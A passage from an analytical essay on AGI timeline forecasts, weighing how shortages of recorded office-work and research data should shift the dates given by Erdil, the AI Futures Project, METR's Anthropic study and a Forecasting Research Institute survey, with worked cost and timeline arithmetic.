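The arithmetic is right if these are working years of 2,000 hours. Four months of full-time work is about 640 hours, so 1,000 people would record about 640,000 hours, or 320 years. That is more than six times what Xiaomi recorded for all its tasks together. At the Chinese price of about $100 an hour, the recordings would cost about $64 million per job, or $64 billion for a thousand jobs.

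But 1,000 people working for four months don't have the same experience as one person working for 300 years. They are better at catching rare events than slow ones. Something that happens to an accountant once in 20 years, such as discovering a fraud, would turn up about 16 times. But if they recorded from May to August, many of them would never close a set of annual accounts, and nobody would see how a decision made in May turned out two years later. Forethought accepts that some skills are specific to one post. An AI system would have to learn those by shadowing the person in that post, and hiring more people wouldn't speed that up.

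Forethought also assumes that by then the learner will need no more data than a person does. If so, 300 years is generous, because most people learn a job in a few years. Nobody knows whether 640,000 hours would be enough for today's systems.

Some companies are already recording computer work on this scale. Sequoia Capital's *Standard Intelligence*, an investor's profile of the start-up of that name, describes a dataset of 11 million hours of actions on computers. That is eleven times as long as Dyna's video, and as long as the recordings Forethought proposes for 17 jobs. A model trained on the dataset can design a gear in 3D software and look for bugs in programs. The profile doesn't list the occupations recorded, so the dataset may include a lot of everyday computer use and very little accountancy.

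AI companies are also paying for work that nobody would otherwise have recorded. In Project Mercury, OpenAI reportedly paid former investment bankers $150 an hour to build financial models. At that rate, 640,000 hours would cost $96 million, which OpenAI could afford for a valuable job. Data suppliers such as Scale AI have moved from casual workers to people with professional qualifications.

Start-ups such as Mechanize instead turn existing software into training environments. In one kind, a model has to rebuild a complicated program that people wrote. A grader can check whether the copy behaves like the original, but there is no equivalent answer key for a task like calming an angry client.

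### Why firms keep their records to themselves

The best records of most office work are already on employers' computers, and employers have reason not to share them. If a company's advantage over its rivals comes from what its staff know, a model trained on its records could make that knowledge available to everyone. Forethought notes that the most successful way to sell AI to businesses today is to promise never to train on their data.

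Forethought's first reply is that an AI developer could pay a company more than it expects to earn from its secrets, perhaps in the developer's own shares, because the resulting model would be useful across the whole economy. This argument is most convincing when many firms hold similar records, since the developer needs only some of them to sell. A firm whose records are essential can hold out for an enormous price. Some chief executives may also refuse because they would rather keep running their business than sell it.

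The second reply, which Forethought finds stronger, is that a developer could make an exclusive deal with one company, training a model on its records and supplying that model to nobody else. The company would keep its advantage, but the knowledge behind it would be in software instead of in its employees' heads.

Exclusive deals, however, rule out pooling data across firms, which is what made Forethought's estimate so large. A firm with 20 accountants would record about seven years of experience in four months, and would need 15 years to record 300. Only very large employers have 1,000 people in the same job. Seven years might be enough for a machine that learns as efficiently as a person, especially if it had already studied accountancy elsewhere. A less efficient learner would need pooled data from many firms, and firms have most reason to refuse deals that allow pooling.

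Even a willing company might not be able to provide the data. Its staff may object to training their own replacement, customers' data may be subject to legal limits, and managers may not trust the developer to keep its promise. Forethought expects competition to overcome most of these obstacles, because once one firm in an industry uses AI successfully, its rivals will be under pressure to follow quickly. It guesses that in competitive industries AI will learn to do most work within a year of a software intelligence explosion. Competitive pressure is weaker in hospitals, courts and government departments, which rarely lose their work to a faster rival.

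## How far missing data should move AGI dates

Few sceptics have turned their doubts about data into a date. Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, did so in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025). He put his median for the full automation of remote work at about 20 years away, or roughly 2045, and gave it a 30% chance of happening within ten years. Remote work here means any job that people could do from home, so his forecast doesn't require robots.

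### A median of twenty years

Erdil based his forecast on revenue because no benchmark measures how close AI is to doing all remote work. He estimated that remote workers worldwide earn about $20 trillion a year. If revenue at the chip company NVIDIA kept growing by the same percentage every year, it would reach that amount in seven or eight years. He expected growth to slow, as it had for internet companies, whose combined revenue doubled every year in the 1990s but has doubled at most twice since, after inflation. Even a moderate slowdown would put AI that can do all remote work decades away.

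Forecasters with earlier dates usually expect a software intelligence explosion to break such trends. Erdil argued that AI progress depends on experiments and real-world data as well as on thinking. A data centre full of automated researchers would multiply only the thinking, and would soon have to wait for the other two. He also thought that a researcher's job involves much of the same messy work as any other office job, so automating it shouldn't be much easier. He called these arguments "not very strong" and still gave about a 10% chance that algorithms would improve ten times faster at some point in the next decade without much new hardware.

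His other argument was a version of Moravec's paradox. In a podcast with Barnett, his colleague at Epoch AI, Erdil suggested judging how hard a skill is for machines by how much people differ at it. Computers needed about 100,000 times more computation, counting better software as extra computation, to go from club level to world champion level at chess. Human brains differ far less than that in size or energy use, so evolution can't have done much to optimise people for chess. By contrast, nearly everybody can carry out a simple plan and change it when something goes wrong. Erdil inferred that evolution had heavily optimised this ability through billions of years of trials in the real world, while developers may struggle to get real-world data cheaply.

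He expected such skills to be expensive for machines too. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic and about 1,000 times faster at translation, but less than ten times faster at tasks like researching a report online. If their advantage keeps shrinking as the tasks get more ordinary, automating all remote work will take at least as much computation as the workers' brains use. For simplicity, Erdil compared AI with everybody's brains, which together do about 10^25 FLOP per second. He projected that in 20 years, $10 trillion a year would buy

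10^13 dollars × 3 × 10^20 FLOP per dollar ÷ 3 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 10^26 FLOP per second

or about ten times as much.

Erdil bases his 20-year forecast on revenue and computing power. He doesn't estimate how many hours of data a machine would need or how long collecting them would take. Missing data matters to his forecast because it blocks a shortcut, and if he is wrong about that, AGI could arrive much earlier.

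### How Erdil's case has fared

AI companies' revenue has grown much faster than Erdil expected. In November 2023, he thought the leading companies might take ten years to reach annual revenue of $30 billion to $100 billion. By May 2026, Anthropic alone was earning at a rate of $47 billion a year, according to *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026). The cost of renting a 2022 AI chip rose by 50% between December 2025 and July 2026, even though the world's supply of AI computing power was tripling every year. Demand for AI seems to be growing faster than manufacturers can supply the chips.

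AI hasn't become as expensive as he expected either, at least for software work. Wiblin cites an analysis by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, which found that completing one of METR's tasks with AI costs about 3% of what a person would charge. That share has barely changed as the tasks have got longer.

But those tasks are well specified. Erdil's argument was mainly about messier work, where it has held up better. In one set of experiments, AI managers ran a real café and a real shop, where they had to deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. Wiblin says AI has improved at this kind of work from "catastrophic failure to mere failure". Nobody knows whether the gap between AI's performance on well-specified and messy work is closing, because no test measures both on the same scale.

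Erdil has changed his own dates. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that by late November 2026 Erdil's median for full automation was 2040. Erdil also gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. In 2025 he had given 10% over a whole decade, though for a slightly different event that excluded much growth in hardware.

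He may change his AGI date again soon. In 2025, he told Barnett that models getting good at video games they had no walkthrough for would change his mind more than revenue growth had. He now expects AI to be able to beat any game on Steam, a large online games shop, in 2027. He also expects it to control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed.

### The forecast for 2027

Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, forecast much earlier dates in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published on 10 November 2026. All the forecasters think a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down a lot. They define this roughly as the point when a company would rather rely on its AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that, before 2028,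 AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks and be able to automate all white-collar work.

Their main evidence was a METR study of Anthropic. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, explains that METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. It estimated that the combined test score of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR then guessed that AI might account for about 80% of the current speed-up. Together, those figures imply that AI has multiplied the pace of progress by

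1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7

The forecasters' model had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November 2026, even with Kokotajlo's settings, which were the most aggressive in the group. When the forecasters kept only the simulations that matched that effect, the median date for the automated researcher was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

The model has no separate term for data. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) explains that the model implicitly assumes that progress in data is proportional to progress in algorithms. If automated researchers improve algorithms five times as fast, the model in effect assumes that data improves five times as fast too, even if some of that data records decisions whose results take years to appear. Eli Lifland guessed that modelling data would make the dates a bit later. In December 2025,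 he moved his own median for the full automation of coding from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for data shortages and unknown mistakes in the model. His allowance for data alone was therefore probably less than a year and a half.

Kokotajlo thought that only two limits on current methods were especially plausible: poor data efficiency and the inability to keep learning after training. But he doubted that AI had to overcome either before it could automate most AI research. Developers could train models in far more varied environments, and a model that needs many examples could get them from all its deployed copies. Automation would then speed up research, which would produce models that learn better.

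METR's evidence partly supports him. If AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic, missing data hasn't made it useless for research. But the estimated speed-up is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how hard the test questions are assumed to be, and METR removed from the public report its evidence that faster growth in training computation wasn't the cause. Most of the tests also have clear goals and checkable answers, so they measure progress where training data is easiest to make. They are weaker evidence about research taste, for which Forethought expects data to be scarce.

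The forecast for all white-collar work is more vulnerable to missing data. The model estimates general ability from research ability, using a method its makers call very rough, and it includes no stage for collecting data about other jobs. If AI takes over research in July 2027, developers have less than six months before 2028 to train it to beat the best lawyers, accountants and managers. Forethought, which is optimistic about this stage, expects the data collection alone to take months. The forecast can still come true if existing records cover most of this work, or if AI takes over research early in 2027.

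The group's dates have changed quickly. In December 2025, Kokotajlo's median for the automated researcher was 2031. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) found that every forecaster it tracked who revised a date between January and April 2026 chose an earlier one. Many sceptics remain, but according to Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Patel came to expect superintelligence by 2030 after the METR report.

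### A panel that expects AGI around mid-century

A few months earlier, a larger group had given far later dates. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a 20 April to 11 May 2026 survey of AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good prediction records). To count as AGI in the survey, a system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, and cost no more than five times as much as human labour.

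The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming this happens, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. The experts gave a 25% chance of it happening by 2039 and 75% by 2065.

These dates leave out the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century. Including it, the experts' chance of AGI by 2050 is about 0.8 × 50% = 40%, and by 2065 it is 0.8 × 75% = 60%. Their overall median is therefore somewhere in the late 2050s. (This is approximate, because it combines the median answers to two questions.)

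The panel had reason to expect slower progress than there has been. It expected that by the end of 2026, the best model would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a skilled person about three and a half hours. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached three hours and six minutes before the survey closed. The survey also came before METR's study of Anthropic and the autumn's mathematical proofs. The panel would probably give earlier dates if it voted again now, but it is hard to say how much earlier.

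### What each forecast needs

Much of the gap between these dates comes from what each forecaster expects AI to do:

| Forecast | What AI must automate | Data that needs | Does the forecast model data? | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, April 2025 | All remote work | Records of office jobs, including long and untidy tasks | No, but it is a reason to doubt a sudden speed-up | Median about 2045; 30% by 2035 |
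| Patel on Erdil, November 2026 | "Full automation" | At least the same, and physical data if manual work counts | No figure given | Median 2040 |
| Lifland and colleagues, AI researcher | AI research | Code, experiment logs and examples of research taste | Only by assuming that it keeps pace with algorithms | Probably 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, top-expert AI | Virtually all expert tasks and all white-collar work | Records of every kind of office job, or a learner that needs few | Same assumption, with no stage for collecting job data | 35–65% before 2028 |
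| Forecasting Research Institute | 90% of non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | Records of every such occupation, though not every task | Left to each panellist | 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, if it comes by 2100 |

None of these forecasts, except perhaps Erdil's latest, requires AI to do manual work, so the shortage of robot data does little to directly delay the AGI they predict. It would delay AGI only under a definition that includes jobs such as plumbing or nursing.

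For the same reason, a critic who wants to refute a forecast about AI research has to show both that machines lack physical experience and that research depends on something they can learn only through a body. Hubert Dreyfus suspected that abstract reasoning depends on such learning, but the proofs of 2026 make that hard to believe for mathematics, at least. Erdil's objection is more relevant because it concerns the messy parts of the research job.

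Early success in AI research could matter a lot even if AGI is defined to include manual work. 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?* points out that systems with superhuman coding and scientific reasoning might be enough to enable AI research and robotics, whatever people call them.

Surveys are a poor guide to how much physical data matters, because the wording of a question can change the answer by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI academics, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of every occupation. Since occupations are made up of tasks, the extra 69 years can't come from a need for more data.

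### A worked timeline

If AI has to learn office jobs after it has automated AI research, the date when it can do them all is

date = *A* + *L* + *D* ÷ (*n* × 2,000)

*A* is the date when AI automates AI research, and *L* is the number of years it then takes to design a better learner. *D* is the hours of recorded work the learner needs for each job, and *n* is the number of people recording each job, each for 2,000 hours a year. All the jobs are recorded at the same time.

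The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose AI automates research at the end of 2028 and then spends a year looking for a better learner. If it finds one, the learner needs 200,000 hours of recordings per job, or as much experience as 20 people get in five years each. If it doesn't, developers have to use a learner that needs 50 times as much, or 10 million hours. Suppose also that developers hope to record 1,000 people in each job, but that employers refuse to cooperate and they get only 200:

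| | 1,000 people per job | 200 people per job | Delay from the shortage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better learner | Early 2030 | Mid-2030 | About 5 months |
| No better learner | End of 2034 | End of 2054 | 20 years |

The shortage is equally severe in both rows, but its effect on the date depends on how much data the learner needs. Even partly reducing that need would help a lot. If a learner needed a million hours, collecting them would take six months with 1,000 people per job, or two and a half years with 200.

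Developers could start recording before 2029. If they recorded 200 people per job from the start of 2027, they would have 1.2 million hours per job by the end of 2029. A better learner would then have all the data it needed when it was ready. Without a better learner, developers would still need until the end of 2051 to record the 10 million hours.

Developers could also buy the missing data much more easily in the first case. At the Chinese price of about $100 an hour for robot data, 200,000 hours would cost $20 million per job, or $20 billion for a thousand jobs. Ten million hours would cost $1 billion per job, or $1 trillion for a thousand, which is more than Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together plan to invest in 2026. Developers might pay $1 billion for data on programming or accounting, but probably not for data on jobs that few people do.

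A forecaster who is unsure about the better learner should therefore change the late part of her forecast more than the median. If she gives the better learner a 70% chance and employers don't cooperate, her median stays in 2030, but the date by which she is 80% confident AGI will arrive moves from 2034 to 2054. If she gives it only a 40% chance, the data shortage delays her median by 20 years as well.

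A shortage of data about AI research delays *A* instead. If teaching AI systems research taste took two extra years, every date in the table would be two years later. Lifland's adjustment, though only a guess, suggests a delay of about a year is reasonable. That delay adds to the time AI needs to learn the other office jobs, so a forecaster who accepts 2027 for the automated researcher should still expect AI that can do all office work later than Lifland and colleagues do.
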